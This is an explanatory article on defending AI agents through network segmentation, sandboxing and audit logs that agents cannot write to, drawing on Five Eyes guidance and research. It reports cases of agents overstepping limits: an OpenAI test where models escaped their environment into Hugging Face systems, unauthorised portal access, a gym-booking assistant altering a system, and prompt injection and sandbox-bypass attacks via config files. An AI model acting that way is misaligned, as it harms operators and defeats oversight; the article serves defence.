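# Isolating High-Risk AI Agents and Keeping Them from Writing Their Own Logs

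## What the security agencies advise, and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on files, networks and other systems without a person approving every step. People use agents to write software, configure computers, keep calendars and handle office work. The access that makes this possible also lets an agent do harm, and an agent that can reach the records of its own activity can corrupt those too. One defence is isolation, which confines a running agent so that it can affect anything outside only through chosen, checked channels. The other is a protected audit log, stored where the agent cannot write to it, which people later use to establish what was done, when and under whose authority.

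Six government cyber agencies recommend both defences in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it with "Artificial Intelligence" spelled out in the title. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, describes the 30-page document, which has more than 100 recommendations, as the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents.

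Three of those recommendations stand under the heading "Isolation", in a part written mainly for the companies that sell agents and the organisations that run them:

1. Use isolation and segmentation to limit the blast radius when an agent fails. Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and allowing only named connections between them. The blast radius is everything that can be damaged once a given agent or component is compromised.
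2. Separate high-risk agents into distinct domains.
3. Isolate agents in enclaves, meaning closed-off environments, with no write access to logs.

A scenario elsewhere in the guidance illustrates the first of these. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets, without reviewing what the component may do. An attacker takes over the component. Because little separates the support agent from the organisation's other agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. Security engineers call this lateral movement, going from one compromised system to others it can reach.

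Each of the three recommendations is one line long, and the agencies ask for isolation only "where possible". They do not specify what a "domain" is. It could be a network segment, a separate machine, or a separate set of accounts and administrators, and each protects against different things. The recommendation about logs also needs some interpretation, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask elsewhere that agentic systems produce comprehensive records of their actions and decisions. The two requests are compatible only if some component other than the agent writes the records.

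### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, nearly always a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. Tools are programs that the model can call to write a file, search the web, send an e-mail or run a command. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. The surrounding software, which engineers call the runtime or the harness, connects these parts and executes the model's tool calls. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites benchmark results in which a well-built harness mattered as much to an agent's cyber capability as the model did.

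*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows one request through such a system. A user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime puts the request into a list of messages, along with the user's location from memory, the chat history and descriptions of the available tools. The model processes the list and generates a call for a weather lookup. The runtime performs the lookup and appends the result to the list. The model then processes the longer list and generates a call to write a file. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps.

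In this design, the model never accesses the file system directly. It outputs a request for other software to carry out, so the request can be checked first. A weakness of this design is that everything the model reads, whether its owner's instructions or a stranger's web page, arrives in one shared list of text.

### Three ways an agent goes wrong

Prompt injection exploits that shared list. An attacker places text in material the agent will read, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The agencies' example is a phishing e-mail that persuades an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker only needs a way to get text to the model and can do this without a password or access to the organisation's network. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the Australian agency regards the weakness as permanent and urges controls in the harness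 instead.

An agent can also make a mistake. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an accident at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. During a routine job, the company's agent found that some credentials did not match and responded by wiping the live database and its backups. The company's chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. By this account, which is the company's own, the permissions caused the accident at least as much as the model did.

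Agents can also pursue a task past the authority their users gave them. In the agencies' hypothetical case, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they cause reboots. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on press reports of a real case, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. Although nobody had attacked it, the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo.

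In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI models, set to solve a cyber security benchmark, left their intended environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the episode is poor evidence about ordinary deployments, but it does illustrate what an agent may do to a boundary between it and its goal. Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* reports a later case, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Services Australia portal that held Medicare statistics. According to the magazine, the Australian agency found that the agent had identified vulnerabilities on its own and attempted further actions without direct human authorisation.

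The causes differ in how hard they test a defence. Taking away a permission will usually stop a blunder like the one at PocketOS. But an attacker who steers an agent through injected text will try another route when the first is closed, and an overly persistent agent may do the same, so a boundary against them has to withstand repeated attempts to get past it. With isolation, the operator doesn't need to guess the cause in advance, because an agent with no path to the billing system can't reach it, whether it has been hijacked or is just confused.

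### Which agents are high-risk

The agencies use the term "high-risk agents" without defining it. A workable definition is an agent whose access, autonomy or exposure to untrusted content would make its failure seriously damaging (the EU AI Act uses "high-risk" in a separate, legal sense). The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave similar criteria in parliament in October 2026. She said limits on an AI system should depend on the sensitivity of the data and systems involved, the system's autonomy, and how severe and how reparable the harm could be.

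An agent that drafts answers to customers' questions from a manufacturer's own published manuals, for a member of staff to edit and send, is low-risk. It sees little that an outsider could have planted and cannot act on anything, so the worst it can do is produce a bad draft. The guidance gives an example of a high-risk agent: a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and approves payments by itself. In the agencies' scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The organisation had checked the agent's permissions only once, when it first deployed the agent, and the risk had grown since then as other agents came to trust its output.

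The agencies say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

Read strictly, this would leave no high-risk agents for the advice on separation to cover. The agencies probably included that advice because they expect many organisations to go further than they recommend, and because they know that a simple task can come with broad permissions. Installing patches is routine work, but an agent allowed to write anywhere on every company device is high-risk. The Australian agency's July notice is also slightly softer than the joint text, as it refers to beginning with clearly defined, lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

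An organisation that does go further cannot justify doing so by pointing to isolation, because the agencies never say that an enclave makes a sensitive task suitable for an agent. They ask operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises companion advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. Containing and monitoring are roughly what isolation and a protected log are for. On that reading, a high-risk agent needs both defences before deployment, but they leave a good deal still to do.

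### Least privilege, confinement and the reference monitor

The idea behind this advice is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. A less often quoted reason is that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine because fewer held it.

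Butler Lampson had named the confinement problem two years earlier. A customer who runs someone else's program on private data wants to be sure that the program will not pass the data on. Cutting the program off from everything else would prevent this, but Lampson thought that rule impractical because useful programs depend on other programs. Once some connections are open, information can leave through them. It can also leave through effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the machine. The problem is sharper with an AI agent, because people want it for its ability to reach other systems.

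The third idea, the reference monitor, comes from James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the United States Air Force. A reference monitor stands between programs and the resources they try to use, and allows or refuses each access. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to be invoked for every access, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A written instruction to the model does not meet those requirements for a monitor. The model may or may not follow it, later text can displace it, and nobody can exhaustively check a large language model. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about the instruction files that popular agents use for security guidance, which only the model interprets. They liken the model to an untrusted user of an operating system and the runtime to the kernel, the privileged core that decides what users' programs may do. They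 examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so privilege did not separate the access checks from the input they were meant to guard against. Those four are unusually open and extensible, so the result may not apply to agents that a vendor hosts and controls more tightly. *Securing AI testing environments*, from the Australian Signals Directorate, addresses a different setting but similarly cautions organisations that test agents against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

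For agents, the closest component to Anderson's monitor is a supervisor, which is software outside the agent that checks the agent's requests, carries out those it allows, and records them.

### Why the two defences belong together

Suppose a shop lets an agent read customers' mail and issue refunds of up to 100 dollars, with a daily ceiling, and gives it access to nothing else. A fraudster then hijacks the agent with a message. Isolation keeps the payroll and supplier contracts out of the agent's reach, and the ceiling limits how much the shop can lose in a day. But the fraudulent refunds look just like the honest ones, because the agent was allowed to make both. To tell them apart, the shop needs a record of each refund and of the message the agent read before issuing it. Without that record, the shop knows little beyond its maximum loss and has to review every refund the agent ever made.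 If the agent could have edited the record, the shop may be worse off than with no record, because its staff might believe a falsified one.

A log without isolation is no better. Even a perfect record of the deletion at PocketOS would not have restored the database. Also, any agent that can reach the log can damage it; the agencies' own scenarios include an update agent that deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to. Isolation keeps the log out of reach. The log, in turn, records the requests that the supervisor refused, which are often the earliest sign that an agent is trying to exceed its limits.

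AI developers recommend a similar pairing. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists sandboxing (running an agent in a confined environment) and least-privilege access among the controls available to organisations that deploy agents. It also lists audit logs for investigating incidents, but recommends them only "where appropriate", which is weaker than the six agencies' advice.

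Even a protected log may not reveal an attack. In the procurement scenario, the attacker acted through the agent's trusted identity, so the audit trail looked legitimate and delayed detection, although nobody had altered it. Preventing the agent from writing to the log preserves an accurate record of the actions taken under its name, but whoever reads the log still has to judge whether those actions should have been allowed.

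## How segmentation limits what a compromised agent can reach

To stop an attacker from moving between agents, as in the agencies' support-desk scenario, an organisation has to work out which connections its agents need and block all others. It also has to enforce these rules somewhere a hijacked agent cannot change them.

### Drawing the boundaries

Segmentation begins with a list of the agents, the tools each one can call, the data stores each can read or change, and the background services they all depend on, such as the directory that handles logins. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) suggests drafting this list from a system's existing traffic and then checking it for gaps. Past traffic predicts an agent's behavior less reliably than ordinary software's, since an agent may later choose a different tool for the same job.

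Staff then sort the list into groups by both risk and function. An agent that reads customers' mail and an agent that pays refunds both belong to customer service, but they should be in separate groups because the mail reader takes in text from strangers and the refund agent moves money.

By default, the network blocks every connection between groups. Administrators open only the connections the work requires, specifying the source, destination and service for each. For instance, the support agent may contact the order-status service but not the database behind it. Blocking a forgotten dependency will break something, so CISA suggests that organisations first run new rules in a permissive mode, which flags violations without blocking them. The rules won't stop an attacker during this trial, which is a reason to keep it short for a high-risk agent.

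The last decision is where to enforce the rules. The options are network equipment, the software that hosts virtual machines, the cloud provider's controls, or a program on the agent's own computer. A program on the computer has more information about which application and user are behind a connection, but an agent with administrator rights there can switch it off. Similarly, an agent that manages cloud systems and is allowed to edit firewall rules can give itself access to whatever those rules protect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and that prohibition should also cover firewall rules.

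### Zones, workloads and identities

The coarsest form of segmentation divides a network into a few large zones, such as one for software development and one for live systems. Zones are easy to manage, but an intruder inside one can try to access every other system in it. Microsegmentation puts a boundary around each workload (an application or service and the machines that run it), so that a server can communicate only with the servers it needs to do its job. CISA acknowledges that fine-grained segments are harder to develop and maintain.

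Rules of both kinds usually identify machines by their network addresses, so an attacker who takes over an allowed machine gets its access. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2026) illustrates this with two employees. A firewall lets Alice's computer reach a sensitive server and blocks Bob's. Bob sends Alice a phishing e-mail, installs a back door on her computer and connects to the server from there. The firewall can't distinguish his traffic from hers, because the rule covers every program on her computer.

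NetZone, a system from Bajaber and colleagues, ties network access rules to a person's identity. Each running program has a credential that lists the machines its user may reach. Software in the operating system attaches the credential to outgoing traffic, and network switches check it before the traffic arrives. The credential follows the user from machine to machine, so Bob's program on Alice's computer still has only Bob's access. In the researchers' tests, the check added 140 nanoseconds of delay, though the design requires programmable switches and extra software on every computer.

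A coding agent on an engineer's laptop presents the same problem as Bob's back door. NetZone would not solve it if the agent ran under the engineer's account, because the agent would then have the engineer's credential. The agent needs its own identity. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that gives every agent its own digital certificate at startup and lets it reach only the services that a policy explicitly permits. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends giving each agent a separate cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of trusted agents, and refusing any agent that is not listed there.

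An agent hijacked by prompt injection still presents a valid credential, because the attack works from inside the legitimate program. This limit of identity rules matters more for agents than for people. Even so, the rules confine the attacker to what that agent could reach, and the other decisions determine how much that is.

### A model of reach

A directed graph can be used to measure what an intruder can reach. Each agent, tool, data store and service is a node. An edge runs from one node to another if an intruder who controls the first could use a connection to misuse or take over the second. R(a) is the set of everything an intruder can reach from agent a by following any number of edges, including the agent's own data. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in LLM agents, graph-based methods define the scope of an attack similarly, as all the resources a subject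 can access in a permission graph.

If v(x) is the value of item x, then the loss from a compromise of agent a is

L(a) = Σ v(x), summed over every x in R(a).

If p(a) is the chance that someone compromises agent a in a given year, the expected yearly loss is

E = Σ p(a) × L(a), summed over all agents.

Suppose a company has nine agents, each with a data store worth 1 unit and a 2% yearly chance of compromise, so the company can expect 0.18 compromises a year. On a flat network, where every system can connect to every other, each compromise exposes all nine stores, and the expected loss is 0.18 × 9 = 1.62 units a year. If the company divides the agents and their stores into three sealed segments of three, each compromise exposes only three stores, and the expected loss falls to 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 units a year.

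Few companies can seal segments completely. Suppose all three segments use a shared service, such as a login directory or a common memory store, that can reach every segment. An intruder who has compromised an agent takes over this service 30% of the time, and then gets the other six stores too. The average loss per compromise is 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8 units, and the expected loss is 0.18 × 4.8 = 0.864, which is 60% higher than it would be without the shared service.

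Finer segmentation does not remove the problem. If each agent has its own segment and the shared service stays the same, the average loss per compromise is 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 units.

| Layout | Average loss per compromise | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 9 | 1.62 |
| Three sealed segments of three | 3 | 0.54 |
| Three segments and a shared service | 4.8 | 0.864 |
| Nine segments and a shared service | 3.4 | 0.612 |

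In this example, nine segments with the shared service have a higher expected loss than three without it. About 70% of the expected loss in the nine-segment layout passes through that service, so the company would gain more by hardening it than by adding more segments. The calculation understates the risk from the service because it assumes that nobody attacks it directly. A 2% yearly chance of a successful direct attack would add 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 units to the expected loss.

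How far an intruder can get depends partly on which way data flows between segments. An intruder cannot use a service that receives data from every segment to reach other segments if no agent reads from the service and it cannot open connections itself. A shared memory store does provide a path, because an intruder can leave text in it for other agents to read.

These sums ignore overlapping compromises. If attackers compromise two agents on the flat network in one year, the formula counts a loss of 18 units when only nine exist. Correcting for this, with compromises treated as independent, lowers the expected loss only slightly, to about 1.50 units for the flat network and about 0.53 for the three sealed segments.

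The more doubtful assumption is that agents are compromised independently. Nine agents built on the same model might all be vulnerable to the same injected text. If that text reached all nine, the company would lose all nine stores, however it had segmented them.

The model also treats most arrows as either present or absent, whereas real attempts to use a connection often fail. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* 

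A 2025 paper replaces the arrows with probabilities. It estimates how likely an intruder is to get from each machine to each other machine, then averages over all pairs, counting the starting machine as lost. On that measure, the flat network in the example scores 100%, the three sealed segments 33%, and the three segments with a shared service 53%. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) applies a similar idea to software that repairs failing services. Before a repair, a simulation estimates the chance that the repair will degrade each service within a set number of steps, and the system weights each chance by the service's traffic.

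### What studies of ordinary networks found

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed measurements. It uses the firewall rules of two real organisations that had adopted microsegmentation, a university with 300 machines and a care organisation with 238, to compare each network with a flat version of itself. The university's segmented network permitted 4,045 connections, compared with 90,000 in the flat version, and the care organisation's permitted 3,007, compared with 56,644.

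An attack graph for the university maps the sequences of steps an intruder could take, based on a scan of the machines' known vulnerabilities. Segmentation cut the number of shortest attack paths from about 1.63 million to 3,455 and doubled their average length from five steps to ten. The shortest of these paths still took two steps, but the number of two-step paths fell from 359 to 265.

Segmentation had a much smaller effect on what an intruder could eventually reach, which is R(a) in the model. The number of pairs of machines connected by a path of any length fell by only 5.6% at the university and 27.3% at the care organisation. Basta and colleagues attribute the smaller fall at the university to its larger number of management services. Login directories, backup systems and name servers have to communicate with nearly everything, so they remained hubs after segmentation, like the shared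 service in the example.

The 5.6% understates the benefit because an intruder may not be able to exploit a permitted connection. If an intruder has a 30% chance of success at each step, a two-step route works only 9% of the time, and each extra step gives defenders another chance to notice. The researchers' estimate of cumulative risk, which accounts for some of this by combining the routes with the severity of the vulnerabilities along them, fell by 20% on average. For one machine, the estimated chance of compromise fell from 0.8 to 0.64, even though the number of connections and settings that contributed to attacks on it fell from 38 to three. The machine still had its four vulnerabilities and its internet connection.

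The paper summarises its findings as an improvement of 60% to 90%, which overstates how much segmentation would limit the damage from a breach. The flat networks were also hypothetical. The researchers assumed that every machine could contact every other on any port, a worst case that makes any segmentation look more effective by comparison. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation.

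*How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) defines segmentedness as the share of machine pairs that policy forbids from communicating directly, so a flat network scores 0 and a fully disconnected one scores 1. Administrators can estimate it without mapping every connection. Testing 97 randomly chosen pairs is enough to estimate it to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. That sample size is 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1², rounded up, from the standard formula for estimating a proportion in the most uncertain case, where the proportion is 0.5.

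Dube says explicitly that the measure ignores movement through intermediate machines, which can make it seriously misleading. Nine machines split into three sealed segments of three have a segmentedness of 0.75. Nine machines in a chain, each allowed to contact only its neighbours, score 0.78, although an intruder could move along the chain from one end to the other. The measure is useful for noticing that a network has grown more permissive since last year, but an organisation that wants to know its blast radius has to trace the routes an intruder could take.

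Other studies report similar results in less detail. In *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019), more than half of the machines in the network were initially open to compromise. Combining segmentation with hardening greatly reduced that share, but the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from segmentation. Dube's review describes an experiment in which firewalls between zones reduced successful lateral movement during a simulated attack.

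### What exists for agents

No one appears to have published an equivalent comparison for agents, counting what an intruder reaches when the same agents run on a flat network and on a segmented one. The nearest measurement is in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways of containing a fault after an alarm has gone off. Its 1,832 testbed runs included a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a device schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule and then sent commands to a lamp, while a separate automation agent controlled other devices without using the schedule.

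When the alarm came late, blocking the planner's output did not help because the assistant had already read the bad schedule. Thirteen more faulty lamp commands went through per run, as many as with no response at all. Stopping every device command protected the lamp but also halted the healthy automation agent. The researchers' system recorded which agent had read what and used that record to quarantine only the work that depended on the bad schedule. No faulty lamp commands went through after the alarm, and the automation agent carried out all ten of its commands.

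This is evidence for containment along known boundaries, but it doesn't show how much damage fixed segments would have prevented. It does show a weakness in them, because the corrupted entry spread over connections that a sensible administrator would have opened, and no agent exceeded its permissions. When the receiver is an agent, a permitted connection that delivers text can also deliver instructions, so an attacker may find the arrows in the model easier to use between agents than between ordinary servers.

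Studies of how bad information spreads among agents also support the lesson about shared services. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared groups of agents connected in different patterns and found that unsupported claims spread least in rings and most in networks with a few highly connected hubs. In one case in *BlindGuard* (2025), a defence wrongly identified the central agent of a star-shaped group as the attacker and cut its outgoing links. The attack stopped anyway, because the outer agents had no other way to pass it on. These experiments concern messages rather than access to systems, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a company's network. A shared service can act as a hub even if nobody thinks of it as one. In the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, agents used a shared software repository as a message board.

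### What FINOS and Microsoft tell organisations to do

Two published sets of guidance break the agencies' one-line advice into specific tasks. One, *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, is from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, and covers systems in which several agents work together. Under this guidance, institutions classify agents by data sensitivity, privileges and risk, then draw up a matrix of which types may communicate. Filters allow only authorised kinds of data and formats over each permitted connection. Each type of agent gets its own data store, encryption keys and accounts for outside services, with no shared credentials.

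Microsoft's *Define Isolation Requirements for Agent Infrastructure* is shorter and focuses more on network controls. It asks organisations to connect agents to resources through private addresses, limit those connections with network rules, specify which outside destinations an agent may contact, and route internet traffic through one of two Microsoft products. It also asks them to keep agents' data in dedicated storage accounts where appropriate, and to separate the document collections that software searches to supply a model with information, so that one agent or customer cannot draw on another's.

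FINOS goes further on shared resources, the main problem in the worked example. It has a whole part on them, covering separate access points, database roles for each type of agent, and gateways that check which agent is making a request. It also calls for regular tests of the boundaries, including attempts to break through them. Microsoft's page concentrates on setting requirements at the design stage. It rates the impact on users as low because the standards apply only to new agent infrastructure, so they don't cover an organisation's older agents, with whatever access those have accumulated.

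The FINOS approach also has a gap, because it mostly separates types of agent rather than individual agents. If a bank runs 50 copies of a customer-service agent with one data store and one set of credentials, an attacker who compromises a single copy may get the records that all 50 use. The whole type is effectively one segment, so a high-risk type probably needs to be divided further, by customer or by task.

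Neither document gives measurements of how much its controls reduce losses. FINOS acknowledges drawbacks, including slower workflows, more maintenance and a conflict with the business's wish for agents to share data.

### The objection about flexibility

That conflict is the main objection to segmentation. People buy agents for their ability to work out how to do a task using whichever systems turn out to be relevant, and a preset list of permitted connections prevents some of that. Robert Barton of Cisco, whose team has argued for strict segmentation for years, told IT Brew there is a "tug-of-war" between the traditional approach and tools that require agility. He pointed out that the models may be in the cloud, and a company that has sandboxed everything will struggle to use them.

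*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) accepts the trade-off and advises designers to use the tightest containment in which the agent can still do its job. It also gives an example of containment allowing an agent more freedom. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, has a mode that doesn't ask for approval at each step, which is acceptable because the sandbox limits the damage. Without a sandbox, the operator would have to check far more of the agent's actions, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

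The better reply to the objection is that access needn't be permanent. An organisation can open a connection for one task and close it when the task ends. CISA describes advanced microsegments whose boundaries change from moment to moment as access needs change. In the system that Zhan and colleagues built, an agent that delegates work can pass on only permissions that it holds and that the administrator allows for the receiving agent. Each grant has a time limit, and the software ends tasks that overrun. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent in a delegation chain has no more scope or remaining risk budget than the agent above it, the most damage it can do is no greater than the most that agent can do. The proof depends on enforcing the rules and assigning sensible risk values to the resources.

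Access granted for a task has to end reliably when the task does. In the support-desk scenario, the agent kept using authorisation decisions cached at start-up, which let the attacker call account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The decision to open a connection also has to be based on the task a person assigned, because anyone who hijacks the agent can open whatever connections it can get just by asking.

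Temporary access helps least when a task brings sensitive systems and untrusted text together. An agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices needs the payment system while it is reading something an outsider wrote, so closing the connection for the rest of the day gives little protection. The organisation can split the job instead. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate agents for different functions and strict controls on what passes between them. One agent reads the invoice and passes on only an amount, a supplier number and an account number. Ordinary software checks those details against the contract, and then a second agent, which never sees the invoice, makes the payment. A forged invoice can still contain a false account number, but any instructions written in it no longer reach the agent that makes payments.

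## Isolating the machine on which an agent runs

Segmentation controls which other systems an agent can contact, but it does not protect the files and programs on the agent's own machine. A coding agent that a developer starts from the command line has all of that developer's permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it can read private keys, alter unrelated projects and install software. To prevent this, the operator has to confine the agent on the machine. Techniques for doing this differ mainly in how much of the machine the agent shares with other software.

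### From process rules to confidential VMs

A program makes a request to the kernel, called a system call, whenever it opens a file, uses the network or starts another program. The lightest form of isolation is a set of rules under which the kernel refuses some of these requests. On Linux, Landlock restricts the files and network ports a process may use, and seccomp blocks whole kinds of system call. The macOS counterpart is Seatbelt.

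*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two Linux mechanisms in a tool for confining code that agents run. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, and a small supervisor decides questions that arise only while the code runs, such as whether a web request may go to a particular host. In the paper's tests, the Redis database handled about 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside it, a difference within normal variation. The confined process still uses the host's kernel, so one exploitable kernel bug can defeat the rules. Wang and Zheng exclude such bugs from their threat model and recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers.

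A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. Containers on the same host share its kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. Careless configuration can also break this isolation, for example if the container has administrator powers over the host or can access the host's folders. Capable models can find and exploit known weaknesses of both kinds, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

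On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Redis in a Docker container ran at about 76% of its normal speed. In the older comparisons in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026), containers ran at close to full speed, and most of the overhead was in work that reads and writes a lot of data. Containers are usually ranked as stronger isolation than process rules, but since both depend on the same kernel, strict rules may confine an agent better than a loosely configured container.

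gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and makes a narrower range of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker normally has to get through gVisor before attacking the kernel underneath. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20% to 40% on sequential file reads. It considers this acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That is reasonable for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model, but less so for one that repeatedly compiles a large program.

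A microVM has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. The microVM and the host still share the physical hardware and the virtual machine monitor, the host program that provides the VM with a disk and a network connection. An attacker who controls the microVM's kernel still needs a flaw in the monitor or the hardware to reach the host. Firecracker, the monitor Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services, emulates only a few devices, which makes a flaw in it less likely. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker on the grounds that it provides the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own VM.

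All these techniques protect the host from the agent, and a confidential VM also protects the agent from the host. The host of an ordinary VM can read and change the VM's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes hardware designed on the assumption that the host's software is hostile. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the host can't obtain. This would protect an agent working on medical records in a rented data centre from a dishonest administrator there. It does little extra to contain a hijacked agent, which is already confined to a VM, so an operator worried only about the agent has little reason to use it. The protection fails if the processor or its security firmware has a flaw, or if an attacker takes over software inside the VM.

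Confidential VMs slow some programs far more than others. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured an overhead of 0.77% on an arithmetic test, which avoids the input and output operations that cause most of the overhead. In *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Niroula, Shan and Ding (2026) found substantial slowdowns in programs that often hand control back to the host, for instance because their threads keep waiting for one another. Encryption also stops the host from keeping a single copy of data that several VMs share, so fewer VMs fit in the same memory.

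Published start-up times come from different machines and methods:

| Form of isolation | Start-up time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Process rules (Sandlock) | About 6 ms to run a trivial command | Wang and Zheng's measurement, May 2026 |
| Container (Docker) | About 44 times as long, or roughly 260 ms | The same test |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | A comparison value in Wang and Zheng, who did not measure it |
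| MicroVM (Firecracker) | About 100 ms to the low hundreds | Comparison values in Wang and Zheng and *Tracekit Box* |
| Confidential VM | Up to 231% longer than an ordinary VM (AMD) or 394% longer (Intel) | Earlier measurements that Niroula and colleagues cite |

*Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) attributes the slower start of confidential VMs partly to measuring the VM's initial state and validating its memory. The other delays are short compared with a model's response time, so they hardly matter if the operator starts one sandbox per task. They become noticeable when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, which is the case Sandlock addresses.

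### Which files the agent can reach

Even the strongest VM does not protect a folder that the operator shares with it. A sensible file boundary gives the agent a workspace where it may write and some read-only material, and hides everything else. An agent fixing a bug in an online shop might get a copy of the shop's code to edit, plus software libraries and documentation to read. The developer's private keys and other projects would not appear in its file system. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues compared, NemoClaw came closest to this. It runs the whole agent in a sandbox and limits it to specific paths, some of them read-only.

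NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the company's AI Red Team, treats three controls as mandatory. Operators should block network connections except to known-good destinations, block file writes outside the workspace, and block writes to configuration files wherever they are. The operating system should enforce the file rules, because an agent's own software can check a command before it starts but can't control what the resulting program does. The team also recommends six further controls:

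- Block reads of files outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts, not just the agent's commands.
- Use virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.
- Ask the user to approve each exception individually, without treating one approval as permission for later requests.
- Supply secrets through a mechanism that doesn't reveal them to the agent.
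- Manage the sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it.

NVIDIA lists blocking file reads outside the agent's workspace as optional, but it should be mandatory for a high-risk agent. An agent that can read a private key may be able to send it to a destination the operator allows.

When approval requests are frequent, people start approving them without looking, so NVIDIA suggests a tiered policy. A company-wide list blocks the most sensitive files, and no user can override it. The agent can freely read and write files in the workspace, except configuration files. Administrators allow specific exceptions, such as reading one key, and the user decides on anything else case by case.

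### Files that trusted software later runs

Configuration files need special protection because other software acts on them. A code editor may run a task stored in a project folder as soon as someone opens the folder. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, reads settings that can name programs to run. Coding agents have similar files, including ones that define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. These tools often run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. A hijacked agent can therefore put an attacker's code in a workspace file it is allowed to write, and the developer's own software may later run that code outside the sandbox, even though the agent never broke out.

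Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, tested eight attacks of this kind against a list of permitted tools combined with a command sandbox, modelled on those in commercial coding agents, and all eight succeeded. The same defence failed to stop 56 of the full set of 74 attacks, and also six of ten attacks modelled on incidents that researchers had disclosed in 2025 and 2026.

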